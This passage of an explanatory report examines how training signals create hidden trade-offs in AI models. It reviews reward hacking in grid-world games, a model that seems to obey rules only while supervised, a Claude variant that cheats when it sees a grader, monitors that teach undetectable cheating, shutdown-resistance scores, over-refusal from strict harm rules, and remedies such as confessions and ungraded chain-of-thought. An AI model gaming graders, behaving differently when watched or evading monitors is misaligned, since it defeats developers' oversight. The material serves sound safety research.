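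A second experiment tested whether scoring models on accuracy discourages developers from adopting a remedy. Kalai and colleagues had four models answer each SimpleQA question twice, check whether the two answers agreed, and abstain if they didn't. The error rates in the table are calculated from the reported scores and may be off by a point because of rounding.

| Model | Right, without and with the check | Wrong, without and with the check |
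|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Pro | 71%, 61% | 28%, 9% |
| GPT-5 | 49%, 42% | 44%, 14% |
| Grok 4 | 49%, 36% | 47%, 15% |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 37%, 34% | 30%, 20% |

The check made all four models more reliable and less accurate. A developer who compared only accuracy would reject it, but one who also deducted slightly more than half a point per error would choose it for every model.

Kalai and colleagues want tests to state the penalty in the question, which they call an open rubric. With a penalty of 1, stating it raised GPT-5's score without the check from 0.05 to 0.18 and Grok 4's from 0.02 to 0.22. But the check improved scores at that penalty even when the question didn't mention it, so changing the scoring is enough to make the check look worthwhile. Stating the penalty also lets models adjust to it, but they didn't adjust enough. At penalties of 3 and 9, all four models scored below zero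 without the check, so they would have done better by never answering.

Kalai and colleagues also report that a different remedy helped when the stated penalty was zero. In that remedy, the model picked the better of its two answers instead of abstaining.

#### How much the argument explains

The mathematics shows how a model should answer to maximise its score, but it doesn't prove that models guess for this reason. Developers don't necessarily train on these benchmarks. Kalai and colleagues reply that benchmark scores guide the choice of data, methods and model versions. This is plausible, but they didn't train models under different scoring rules to measure the effect. GPT-5-mini abstained on most questions even though accuracy dominated the leaderboards, so developers can evidently resist the incentive.

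Scoring is only half of their explanation. They also prove that pretraining itself produces errors on facts that follow no pattern, even if the training text contains no mistakes. In a simplified setting, if 20% of the birthdays in the text appear only once, a pretrained model should get at least about 20% of birthdays wrong. Later training could teach the model to abstain on such questions, and their scoring argument is meant to explain why it often doesn't.

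Kalai and colleagues concede that users rarely state a confidence threshold, so a test with no stated penalty is closer to ordinary use. Sorting answers into three categories also fails to account for useful hedges such as "I would guess 1962". A penalty also sets how much worse an error is than a missing answer, which should depend on the use. For example, an invented load limit for a lift does more damage than an invented meaning for an acronym.

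Some newer tests do penalise errors. *AA-Omniscience* (2025) introduced a benchmark whose main index subtracts the percentage of wrong answers from the percentage of right ones. Only three of the 36 models tested gave more right answers than wrong ones, so a model that refused every question would score 0 and rank fourth. Anthropic's system card for Claude Opus 4.6 also includes a "net score" that subtracts a point for each error. Kalai and colleagues argue that adding such tests isn't enough and that the established benchmarks need to change, because a few tests that reward caution can't outweigh many that reward guessing.

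### Visible and hidden scores in grid worlds

Researchers can measure a hidden trade-off directly if they know the true objective and keep it out of training. In 2017, Jan Leike and colleagues released AI Safety Gridworlds, a set of nine small games built for this purpose. *Reward Hacking in Language Model Agents* (Çağatan and Zhao, 2026) turns the games into text, so a language model reads a grid of symbols and chooses to move up, down, left or right.

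Five of the games have a visible score, which training can use, and a hidden score that measures what the designers want. In Absent Supervisor, a shortcut to the goal crosses a forbidden tile, and the visible score penalises crossing it only if a supervisor is present. In Boat Race, the visible score rewards moving over arrows, but the designers want full laps of the track. In Tomato Watering, the agent can make all the plants look watered instead of watering them. In Safe Interruptibility, a tile may shut the agent down, and the hidden score falls if the agent resists.

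Çağatan and Zhao first tested four large models without further training, giving each up to 50 moves per game. The table shows average visible scores, then average hidden scores.

| Game | GPT-4.1-mini | GPT-5-mini | Qwen3-235B-Instruct | Qwen3-235B-Thinking |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Absent Supervisor | 14.8, 0.4 | 28.1, 13.4 | 22.5, 5.4 | 25.8, 12.3 |
| Tomato Watering | 10.7, 3.6 | 13.3, 3.4 | 5.0, 5.0 | 7.8, 3.8 |
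| Boat Race | −19.0, −14.0 | 9.4, 12.7 | −19.9, −9.1 | 24.1, 48.4 |
| Safe Interruptibility | −46.6, −45.9 | −33.4, −17.8 | −8.9, 30.4 | −1.6, 41.3 |

Çağatan and Zhao describe the gaps as specification gaming, or exploiting a badly specified objective. But their prompts didn't mention the objective or the rewards, so the models can't have been pursuing the visible score. They may have just taken the most obvious route. When the researchers told Qwen3-235B-Instruct to complete laps in Boat Race, its hidden score rose from −9.1 to 22.0, so ambiguity explains part of its failure. The Thinking version did much better without that instruction.

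A high hidden score can also be misleading. Qwen3-235B-Thinking scored highest on Safe Interruptibility because it misidentified the shutdown tile as an item to collect and moved straight onto it.

#### What reinforcement learning changed

Çağatan and Zhao then trained Qwen2.5 models with 1.5, 3, 7 and 14 billion parameters, using GRPO on the visible score alone. Before training, all four did very badly on both scores. The table shows approximate results after training for the two larger models.

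| Game and model | Visible score, before and after | Hidden score, before and after |
|---|---|---|
| Absent Supervisor, 7 billion | −50, +25 | −56, +10 |
| Absent Supervisor, 14 billion | −63, +40 | −63, +25 |
| Boat Race, 7 billion | −24, +22 | −23, 0 |
| Boat Race, 14 billion | −35, +22 | −29, 0 |

The 7-billion-parameter model's post-training figures for Absent Supervisor come from two of three runs, because the third stalled. The 14-billion-parameter model's runs on both games stopped before the scores had settled.

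Training widened the gap between the scores in both games. But the hidden scores also rose a lot, which contradicts Çağatan and Zhao's claim that training failed to improve hidden performance. The gap was small before training because the models were too incompetent to exploit anything, so it wasn't a sign of safety. In Boat Race, the trained models moved back and forth over one arrow and never learned to complete laps, which would have earned them a hidden score of about 50.

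Average scores in Absent Supervisor may conceal how an agent behaves. In the original game, an agent earns 50 points for reaching the goal, loses 1 for each step and loses 30 for crossing the forbidden tile. The supervisor is present about half the time. Before step penalties, three kinds of behaviour would score as follows.

| Behaviour | Visible score | Hidden score |
|---|---|---|
| Always crosses the tile | 35 | 20 |
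| Crosses only when unsupervised | 50 | 35 |
| Never crosses | 50 | 50 |

The 7-billion-parameter model's scores are each about 10 points below what a model would get by always crossing. The 14-billion-parameter model's hidden score of 25 is too high for a model that always crosses, and both of its scores are about 10 points below what a model would get by crossing only when unsupervised. The larger model may therefore have learned to obey the rule only while the supervisor was present, a switch like the one in Volkswagen's cars. Its hidden score was 15 points higher than the smaller model's, even though its good behaviour may have depended on supervision. Separate scores for supervised and unsupervised games would show whether it did.

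Çağatan and Zhao attribute the failures to a lack of exploration, arguing that the models quickly found a high-reward shortcut and stopped trying other routes. In further runs, they rewarded individual steps more precisely, prompted the models to explore, showed them more of their past moves and added a bonus for varied output. The models still settled on the shortcuts, and a larger bonus made their output incoherent. By contrast, training worked at every model size in Distributional Shift, a game about avoiding lava in which the visible and hidden scores are the same.

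These are toy games and fairly small models, and Çağatan and Zhao say researchers still need to find out whether the results carry over to agents that write code or use tools.

### A procedure for finding hidden trade-offs

Outside a game, nobody has a complete hidden score, so developers have to build partial substitutes. Suppose the company from the first section now uses a chat assistant at its help desk and trains it on customers' satisfaction scores. The developers could look for hidden trade-offs in six steps.

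#### List what the signal leaves out

The developers begin by listing what matters but doesn't affect the satisfaction score. This might include whether the fault comes back, whether the assistant reveals another person's data, and how it treats customers who never fill in surveys. It also helps to list the easiest ways to raise the score without doing better work.

They can then check a sample of the assistant's current replies by hand. By the covariance law, a quality that tends to be poor in high-scoring replies will probably decline first. The list doesn't show that anything has got worse, and the later steps can't detect a loss in a quality that isn't on it.

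#### Keep one measure out of training and selection

Next, the developers choose a way to measure an important item on the list, and they don't use that measure to train the assistant or to choose between versions. They might phone a random sample of customers a week later to ask whether the repair lasted. If satisfaction rises but fewer repairs last, they have found a loss that the training signal doesn't show.

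Choosing a version by its score can make that score misleading, even when no score is used in training. Suppose 20 versions are equally good and the developers measure each with a typical error of 1 point. On average, the version with the best score will look about 1.9 points better than it is. If the developers reject a version because of the phone survey and try again, the survey also becomes part of selection. They then need a fresh sample, and ideally a different measure, for the final check. A held-out measure can show that a version got worse at something, but it can't show why.

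#### Plot the objectives together

The developers can plot every version's satisfaction score against its rate of lasting repairs. They can discard any version that is worse than another on both measures, and then have to choose among the rest. Janiak and colleagues' charts of five objectives, for example, show choices that a ranking by any single objective would have hidden. DPO and KTO led on factuality on unfamiliar data, while DPO and PPO, a standard reinforcement learning method, led on safety. PPO best combined conciseness with proactivity.

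A second plot, with one point per conversation, shows whether the same conversations meet both objectives. Neither plot can show the true frontier, because an untested version might do better on both objectives.

#### Compare with models trained on one objective

The developers can measure the effect of joint training by training one assistant only for satisfaction, another only for lasting repairs and a third for both. If each specialist does much better than the joint model on its own objective, combining the objectives reduces performance on both.

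The comparison doesn't show whether that shortfall comes from conflict or interference. If some replies satisfy customers and fix the fault for good, at least part of it is probably interference. Retention scores summarise such comparisons, but they aren't very informative if the specialists have simply learned opposite habits. All the models may also have the same weaknesses if they learn from the same data.

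#### Examine cases where the objectives collide

In most conversations, the assistant can both satisfy the customer and fix the fault. The developers therefore need test cases where it can't easily do both, such as one where the customer insists on a quick workaround that will fail tomorrow. It is especially useful to test the same fault with and without the customer's demand.

Random sampling finds few of these cases. To have an 80% chance of detecting a rise in failures from 10% to 30%, the developers need about 62 collisions for each version. If collisions make up 1% of conversations, that means sampling about 6,200 conversations per version. Writing the cases deliberately takes much less work, but to learn how often such failures happen in use, the developers still need to estimate how common collisions are. Invented cases may also look artificial enough for a model to recognise them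 as tests.

#### Disturb the output

Finally, the developers can change something that shouldn't matter and see whether it affects the results, as when faint noise on CycleGAN's maps ruined the recovered photographs. At the help desk, they could rewrite the assistant's replies in a flat tone without changing the instructions, then ask judges to rate them again. A sharp fall in the ratings would show that they depended heavily on tone.

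The same approach works on inputs. In Absent Supervisor, researchers could add or remove the supervisor's marker and leave the rest of the grid unchanged. If the model took a different route, that would show its behaviour depends on supervision.

If a disturbance has no effect, that rules out only the dependence it was designed to reveal. A large effect isn't always a sign of a fault, since a nervous customer may follow repair instructions better when the assistant sounds reassuring. The developers could check this by comparing how many repairs last with each tone.

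## Ways to reduce the distortion and what they cost

A principal who finds a hidden trade-off can try to reduce the distortion by rewarding the measured work less, changing the signal, withholding some evidence from whoever gives the reward, or writing down which objective comes first. Each remedy has a drawback, and most leave some of the conflict in place.

### Weaker rewards and divided jobs

Holmstrom and Milgrom conclude from their formula for the best bonus that the harder one task is to measure, the less an employer should reward any other task that competes with it for attention. But weakening rewards also loses some gains. At the help desk, dropping the speed bonus altogether would lower the joint surplus from 2.17 to 2.00.

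For a trained model, weakening the reward means optimising less, for example by training for fewer steps or using a larger penalty for moving away from the starting model. In the earlier example of long correct answers and short wrong ones, a larger penalty reduced the fall in accuracy but did not prevent it, and the developers got less of the brevity they wanted.

Holmstrom and Milgrom also advise employers to group tasks into jobs by how easily each task can be measured. One worker takes the measurable tasks and gets strong incentives, while another takes the rest and gets weak ones. A school might have one teacher for basic skills and another for creative thinking.

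Suppose the help desk has two technicians, and each will do one unit of work without a bonus. How tired they get depends only on the total amount of work, not on how it is split between speed and lasting repairs. The desk needs both, so the value it gets is 2 × √(speed × lasting repairs).

| Arrangement | Effort on speed | Effort on lasting repairs | Joint surplus |
|---|---|---|---|
| Both technicians do both tasks, no bonus | 1 | 1 | 3.00 |
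| One task each, bonus for speed only | 1.76 | 1 | 3.36 |
| Manager can measure and reward both tasks | 2 | 2 | 4.00 |

If both technicians did both tasks, any bonus for speed would lead them to stop making lasting repairs. Dividing the tasks between them lets the manager pay for speed without losing those repairs.

The gain from specialization depends on variety not making the work easier. In the original help desk example it does, because a technician who switches between tasks tires more slowly. With those figures, two specialists produce a surplus of 3.5, while two generalists on the best bonus produce 4.33. The tasks must also be separable. If the fast technician leaves botched repairs for his colleague, the conflict still occurs, but at the handover between them.

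Developers can divide the work between models. Anthropic's classifiers, for instance, check for dangerous uses while the assistant writes the answers. But a classifier that can only block a reply can't turn it into a safe and useful one, so an honest user with a dual-use question may get no answer.

Restrictions are another substitute for rewards. Holmstrom and Milgrom observe that an employer can let a salesperson on commission do some personal business at work, because the commission gives her a reason to return to selling. An official on a fixed wage has no such incentive, so his employer relies on rules.

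AI developers use restrictions for a similar reason. OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026) explains that the company trains frontier models in isolated environments without live internet access because it can't yet fully rely on the models' alignment. The company accepts that its safety requirements slow releases. A restriction can block an action without changing the reward for it, so a model may still learn to attempt what it can't do. OpenAI therefore has its strongest models try to break out of these environments.

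### Managers and models with a useful bias

Weak rewards have another drawback if the agent knows something the principal doesn't. A chief executive may see early that a project will be very profitable, and strong incentives encourage him to act on it. In *The Value of Non-Value-Maximizing Managers*, Chaigneau, Edmans and Sahuguet (2026) propose keeping such incentives by appointing a manager who cares more than the owners do about the badly measured goal.

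In their model, a manager divides a resource between profits and "impact", such as environmental benefit. He privately learns how much an extra unit would raise measured impact (e₁) and measured profit (e₂), each of which averages 1. The owners pay him b₁ and b₂ for the two measures. He also has a preferred division, and c sets how much he dislikes departing from it. He chooses

share for impact = preferred share + (b₁e₁ − b₂e₂) / c

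Measured profit tracks real profit well, so the owners want a high b₂ to make the manager act on what he knows. But if b₂ is higher than b₁, the average share for impact falls below his preferred share by (b₂ − b₁)/c. Raising b₁ would correct the average, but it would also encourage him to chase a poor measure of impact. The owners do better by choosing a manager whose bias towards impact exactly offsets the gap.

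The table applies the paper's formulas to invented figures. The correlation between measured and true results is 1 for profits and 0.2 for impact. The standard deviations are all 1, and so are the costs of departing from the manager's and the owners' preferred divisions.

| Arrangement | Pay for impact (b₁) | Pay for profits (b₂) | Average share for impact | Gain over a fixed division |
|---|---|---|---|---|
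| Manager shares the owners' preferences | 0.23 | 0.37 | 13 points too low | 0.207 |
| Manager with the best bias, 20 points towards impact | 0.20 | 0.40 | As the owners want | 0.220 |
| Owners know everything and decide themselves | – | – | As the owners want | 0.500 |

The bias restores the average share but adds only about 6% to the gain. A manager with twice the ideal bias would be worth no more than an unbiased one, and a manager with more than twice the ideal bias would be worth less. If the owners could measure both goals with equal accuracy on the paper's scale, an unbiased manager would be best.

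The owners also need to know what a candidate really cares about. In an extension of the model, managers signal their preferences through costly acts such as donations, and may exaggerate or understate them. The argument is theoretical. Chaigneau and colleagues point out that it could explain why companies with a stated social purpose mostly tie executive pay to the share price, but a company that only pretended to have a purpose would do the same.

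#### Values before rewards

Developers could similarly teach a model to care about unmeasured qualities before they start rewarding measured ones. The penalty for moving away from the starting model then acts like the manager's dislike of departing from his preferred division. When a model chooses between careless and careful answers, the result is

final odds of a careless answer = starting odds × e^(reward lead / β)

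Suppose careless answers score 0.2 points higher than careful ones, and the developers want no more than 10% of answers to be careless. With β at 0.2, the starting model can give careless answers at most about 4% of the time. With β at 0.02, the limit falls to about one answer in 200,000. In the economic model, the manager's preferences stay fixed, whereas training changes the same parameters that hold an AI model's values. Instilled values therefore offer much less protection if the later training is intense.

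Astral Codex Ten's *Mysteries Of AI Generalization* describes an August 2026 experiment in which Qi and colleagues at Anthropic trained a version of Claude on the worst training environments they could find, many of which encouraged cheating. The model often cheated on graded tasks. It behaved no worse than the ordinary model on tests that didn't involve hacking or grading, and still refused to help with a terrorist plot. But the researchers could get it to misbehave in such cases by telling it that it would be graded and making a grader clearly visible.

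Even after extensive training that rewarded bad behavior, the model evidently still behaved well, but only in some settings. Like the car that ran cleanly in the laboratory, it behaved differently when tested, but it behaved worse rather than better. A company could not rely on such a model to behave well on work that looked graded.

### More measures and more careful updates

A principal who distrusts one measure can add others. In reinforcement learning, developers often add a monitor, such as a second language model that reads each attempt and flags cheating, and lower the reward for flagged attempts. *Reducing Reward Hacking by Localizing Bad Behavior Instead of Penalizing It* (Hu, Ward and colleagues, 2026) warns that this penalty can teach the model being trained to cheat in ways the monitor can't detect.

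Suppose that at the start, 69% of a model's attempts are honest, 30% are cheats that the monitor flags, and 1% are cheats that it misses. Honest attempts average 0.5 points, flagged cheats get 0, and missed cheats get 1. The table shows the results of applying the update rule from the covariance law.

| Total step size | Cheating the monitor flags | All cheating |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 30% | 31% |
| 4 | 5% | 14% |
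| 8 | 0.4% | 44% |

The monitor helps at first, and even at the end cheating is below the 96% that training would produce without it. But a developer who watched only the flags would think the problem was almost gone when it was worse than at the start.

Changing the measures from time to time helped the simulated organisations with many goals. It helps less in model training, because if each step uses one of three scores at random, the updates over many small steps average out to those of an equally weighted sum. Replacing a score that the model has learned to exploit helps until the model learns to exploit the new one.

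#### Removing what the model learned from cheating

Hu and colleagues instead use the monitor's flags to decide which parameters to update. Their method, GRAFT, adds two sets of parameters to the model, called adapters. Flagged attempts update only the first adapter, while other attempts update both. After training, the developers keep the second adapter and remove the first, which may remove much of the cheating. In tests on small models with simple monitors, this prevented some cheating that the monitors couldn't detect.

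The accompanying paper, *Gradient Routing Localizes and Removes Unintended Behaviors in RL* (2026), reports that GRAFT often does worse on the intended task than lowering the reward does. One reason is that the model may never produce an honest solution during training, so there is none to reinforce. Another may be that useful skills end up in the adapter the developers throw away. GRAFT can also fail to remove the cheating.

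OpenAI recommends the more usual remedy of penalising attempts to exploit a test. According to The Indian Express' *How OpenAI plans to make training AI models safer*, the company's guidelines of September 2026 call for graders that do this. They also call for developers to clean up the training tasks so that models have no loopholes to exploit. A developer with several monitors could combine the two approaches to flagged attempts, using some monitors to lower rewards and others to direct updates.

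#### Trusted directions

Another proposal is to restrict every update, whether or not anyone has detected cheating. In *Directional Alignment Mitigates Reward Hacking in Reinforcement Learning for Language Models*, Deng, Huang and colleagues (2026) compared how a model's parameters changed in a clean training run and in one where the model learned to cheat. For each run, they measured the similarity between the main direction of change at step 20 and at step 80, where 1 means identical. The clean run averaged about 0.8. The cheating run averaged about 0.2 lower, with some of its layers below 0.1.

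Their method takes three steps:

1. Briefly train the model on clean examples with known good answers.
2. Find the few directions that account for most of the change in its parameters.
3. During reinforcement learning, keep only the part of each gradient that lies along those directions, with more weight on the larger ones.

They tested this on Qwen2.5-3B-Instruct with 24,379 mathematics problems. The prompts contained a loophole that let the model earn rewards without solving the problem. The table shows the true reward, which they measured without the loophole. An epoch is one pass through the problems. Gradient regularisation and SAM are existing methods that make training smoother.

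| Method | Best result | After one epoch | After two epochs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary training | 0.505 | 0.190 | 0.000 |
| Gradient regularisation | 0.509 | 0.39 | 0.000 |
| SAM | 0.525 | 0.44 | 0.000 |
| One trusted direction | 0.522 | 0.516 | 0.514 |
| Five trusted directions | 0.530 | 0.518 | 0.529 |
| Ten trusted directions | 0.541 | 0.532 | 0.510 |

The smoother methods only delayed the collapse, so relying on gentler optimisation is risky. Restricting the directions worked much better within two epochs. But the runs with five and ten directions avoided cheating only until about step 200, and two epochs end at about step 190, judging by the reported batch sizes, so the table probably stops just before those runs began to cheat. The run with one direction avoided cheating for the full 400 steps, but the restriction left the model less freedom to learn.

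Ordinary training reached 0.505 before it collapsed, less than four points below the best result in the table. A developer who could see the true reward could get most of the benefit by stopping training at the right moment. The new method is more useful when the true reward is hidden, but it requires examples known to be clean. It also offers no special protection for qualities that the clean examples do not cover.

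Deng and colleagues call the study preliminary. It covers one small model and one loophole. It also doesn't include a run that differed only in taking smaller steps, so we can't tell how much of the delay came from slower learning. Their comparison doesn't show that changing direction causes cheating either, since a model that learns a new trick will probably move in a new direction anyway.

### Rewarding honesty apart from the task

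Developers can train a model to report its bad answers rather than try to prevent all of them. OpenAI's *How confessions can keep language models honest* (2025) describes an experiment with a version of GPT-5 Thinking. After its main answer, the model is told to write a "confession", in which it lists the instructions the answer should have met, assesses whether the answer met each one and notes any uncertainties. A separate reward model scores the confession for honesty. That score does not affect the reward for the main answer, so the model loses no reward by admitting that it cut corners. ML Safety Newsletter's *Training LLMs for Honesty via Confessions* adds that the researchers used this procedure 25% of the time within ordinary training.

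In one example, a user asked for a letter whose sentences alternated between 12 and 18 words. The model wrote "(12)" or "(18)" after each sentence, but some of the counts were wrong. In its confession, it reported that it had not met the requirement.

Across tests designed to provoke misbehaviour, the model broke an instruction and failed to confess in an average of 4.4% of cases. The 4.4% is a share of all cases, including those where the model followed its instructions, so the share of violations it failed to confess is higher. If it broke instructions in 20% of cases, for example, it failed to confess more than a fifth of its violations. OpenAI says nearly all the failures to confess came from confusion, such as when an instruction was ambiguous or the model hadn't noticed its mistake.

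Stronger evidence comes from a run in which a weak model judged both the main answers and the confessions. As training went on, the weak judge rated the main answers higher while a stronger judge found them less accurate. But the confessions grew more accurate, and eventually the model confessed to almost every violation. OpenAI's explanation is that telling the truth is usually easier than inventing a consistent story that will satisfy a judge. This may not hold for a more capable model or a longer training run, and the experiment used relatively little computation.

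Confessions don't prevent misbehaviour or decide how to balance objectives, as OpenAI acknowledges. Because they deal with instructions, they may also miss a gradual decline in something that no instruction covers. Developers could undermine them without noticing. If they release whichever version confesses to the fewest violations, they will favour models that confess less as well as models that behave well. Austin's doubts about information that managers promise not to use against their staff apply here too, though the pressure comes from selection rather than fear.

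### Keeping reasoning out of the graders' view

Many models write out their reasoning, called a chain of thought, before they answer. *Chain of Thought Monitorability* (2025) argues that this reasoning may contain information that training rewards a model for leaving out of its answers, such as an intention to misbehave. If graders also score the reasoning, the model may learn to leave that information out there too.

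OpenAI's guidelines in *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training*, published in September 2026, say automated graders should not be able to see a model's step-by-step reasoning, according to The Indian Express. The reasoning then works like the help desk's phone survey, which can reveal a loss because nobody uses it to adjust the assistant.

This separation is easy to break by accident. Redwood Research's *A review of “Investigating the consequences of accidentally grading CoT during RL”* reports that graders saw the reasoning during some of the training of recent OpenAI models. Redwood mostly agreed with OpenAI's analysis, which presented evidence that the mistake had not made the models' reasoning harder to monitor.

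Readable reasoning can also require more computing power. OpenAI's *Evaluating chain of thought monitorability* finds that a smaller model that reasons for longer can match a larger one that reasons briefly, and is easier to monitor. OpenAI calls the extra computation a monitorability tax. Developers who hide the reasoning from graders also give up a direct way to correct bad reasoning. And a model's reasoning may leave out part of what determines its answer, so a chain of thought can look clean even when something is wrong.

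### Writing the priorities down

The remedies so far are meant to protect an objective, but they don't set its priority. Some developers also publish rules, called constitutions or model specifications, and use them in training. A rule that ranks one objective above another can settle a logical conflict, such as the one over the colleague's password.

If a strict ranking always puts avoiding harm before helping, a one-in-a-million chance of harm outweighs any benefit, and the model should refuse almost everything. Most rules therefore include exceptions or leave room for judgement. *Mind the Gap* (2026) notes that annotators and training algorithms then have to choose between conflicting principles, so they have considerable discretion over which answers training favours.

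Zhang, Sleight and colleagues (2025), in *Stress-Testing Model Specs Reveals Character Differences among Language Models*, looked for such gaps in research involving Anthropic. They began with 3,307 values that Claude models had expressed in real conversations, picked 150,000 random pairs and had language models write requests that set the two values in each pair against each other. One request was for an exciting story, with no moral lesson, about teenagers who shoplift. The researchers gave the requests to 12 models and scored from 0 to 6 how strongly each answer favoured each value. Over 70,000 of more than 300,000 varied requests produced substantial disagreement across most of the models.

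They then checked five OpenAI models' answers against OpenAI's specification, which was the only detailed one public at the time. Three models from different companies acted as judges, and an answer passed if at least two of them found it compliant.

| Requests | All five answers pass | All five answers fail |
|---|---|---|
| Random sample | 76.1% | 1.1% |
| OpenAI models disagree strongly | 17.9% | 5.1% |

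When five models give different answers to a question and none complies with the specification, this suggests that no answer could. In some cases the specification did contradict itself. It told models to assume users had good intentions but restricted risky information, so either answering or refusing could break a rule. But the question may also have been so hard that all five models missed an answer that complied.

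The judges had trouble applying the rules too. Any two judges agreed on about 68% to 77% of answers. By majority vote, all five answers failed for 9.7% of the requests with the most disagreement, but that rose to 49.4% if one judge's objection was enough to fail an answer. One user wanted a science curriculum without evolution or climate change. One judge passed the model's answer because it contained nothing false, and another failed it for leaving out established science.

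Rules can also be too loose to distinguish good answers from poor ones. When a user asked how to build weapons for self-defence, every OpenAI model refused, and every refusal was judged compliant. Some models also suggested legal ways to stay safe, while others offered nothing more. A developer who tracked only compliance would miss that difference in helpfulness.

When the rules allow more than one response, a model's response depends on its habits. Zhang and colleagues found that Claude models tended to prioritize ethical responsibility, Gemini models emotional depth, and OpenAI's models and Grok efficiency. Stress tests can help the people who write the rules find where a rule needs an example or a clearer order of priority. But the test requests were artificial, so the failure rates don't measure how often these gaps matter in ordinary use.

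### Weights that users can set

People may reasonably want different balances. A pupil may need a full explanation, while an engineer may want only the result. Chen and colleagues' method for conflicting gradients, described earlier, lets the user choose the weights, but it applies them during training, so each new balance requires another training run.

Rewarded soups, which Alexandre Ramé and colleagues proposed in 2023, avoid the extra runs. The developers train one copy of a model for each objective, starting from the same parameters, and then average the copies:

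combined parameters = λ × (copy trained on accuracy) + (1 − λ) × (copy trained on brevity)

The user can change λ at any time without further training. To see why this can work, suppose that training with a penalty β multiplies each answer's probability by e^(r₁/β) in one copy and e^(r₂/β) in the other, before rescaling. If the logarithms of the probabilities change in proportion to the parameters, averaging the copies multiplies each probability by

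e^((λr₁ + (1 − λ)r₂)/β)

Training on the weighted sum would have given this same result, though a real network matches it only approximately. The method also shares the weighted sum's limits, so no setting of λ would make the half-correct answer from the earlier example rank first.

The control can also be very sensitive. In the example with two kinds of answer, where the starting model is correct 70% of the time and β is 0.1, answers are correct about 15% of the time at an accuracy weight of 0.3, 51% at 0.4, and 86% at 0.5. A small adjustment may give the user a very different assistant, so developers need to test many settings and show what each one does.

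They also have to limit the range if an objective protects other people, since a malicious user would turn harmlessness down to zero. The control covers only scored objectives, so moving it can also change unscored qualities, such as the warnings about doubtful steps in the earlier example.

### Removing, moving or revealing the conflict

| Remedy | Effect on the conflict | What the principal still has to decide |
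|---|---|---|
| Weaker rewards | Moves the balance towards unmeasured work | How much measured performance to give up |
| Divided jobs or models | Removes competition within one agent | How much money or computation each task gets |
| Biased managers or instilled values | Moves the balance through selection or earlier training | How strong the bias should be |
| More measures | Moves the pressure to whatever is still unmeasured | How much each measure counts |
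| Removable parameters or trusted directions | Can remove the effects of a loophole | What counts as cheating or clean data |
| Confessions and ungraded reasoning | Reveal some of the losses | What to do about them |
| Written priorities | Settle the cases that the rules clearly cover | What to do in the other cases |
| Adjustable weights | Reveal the options and let users choose | Which settings to allow |

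A remedy can remove a conflict that comes only from a loophole or a badly worded label. Splitting a job between two technicians can end the competition for one technician's attention, but the manager must still divide her budget between the two positions. None of these remedies can satisfy two objectives that directly contradict each other, such as revealing a password and keeping it secret.

Moving a conflict is worthwhile if the principal prefers the new balance, but some remedies also put the choice where fewer people will examine it. Anyone can read a bonus formula, but it is much harder to find out how strongly a company favoured one kind of manager, or how far a model's early training pushed it towards caution.

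Revealing that a model has got worse at something helps only if someone has the authority and a reason to act on it. Before releasing the GPT-4o update, OpenAI heard its testers' doubts but gave more weight to its favourable test results.
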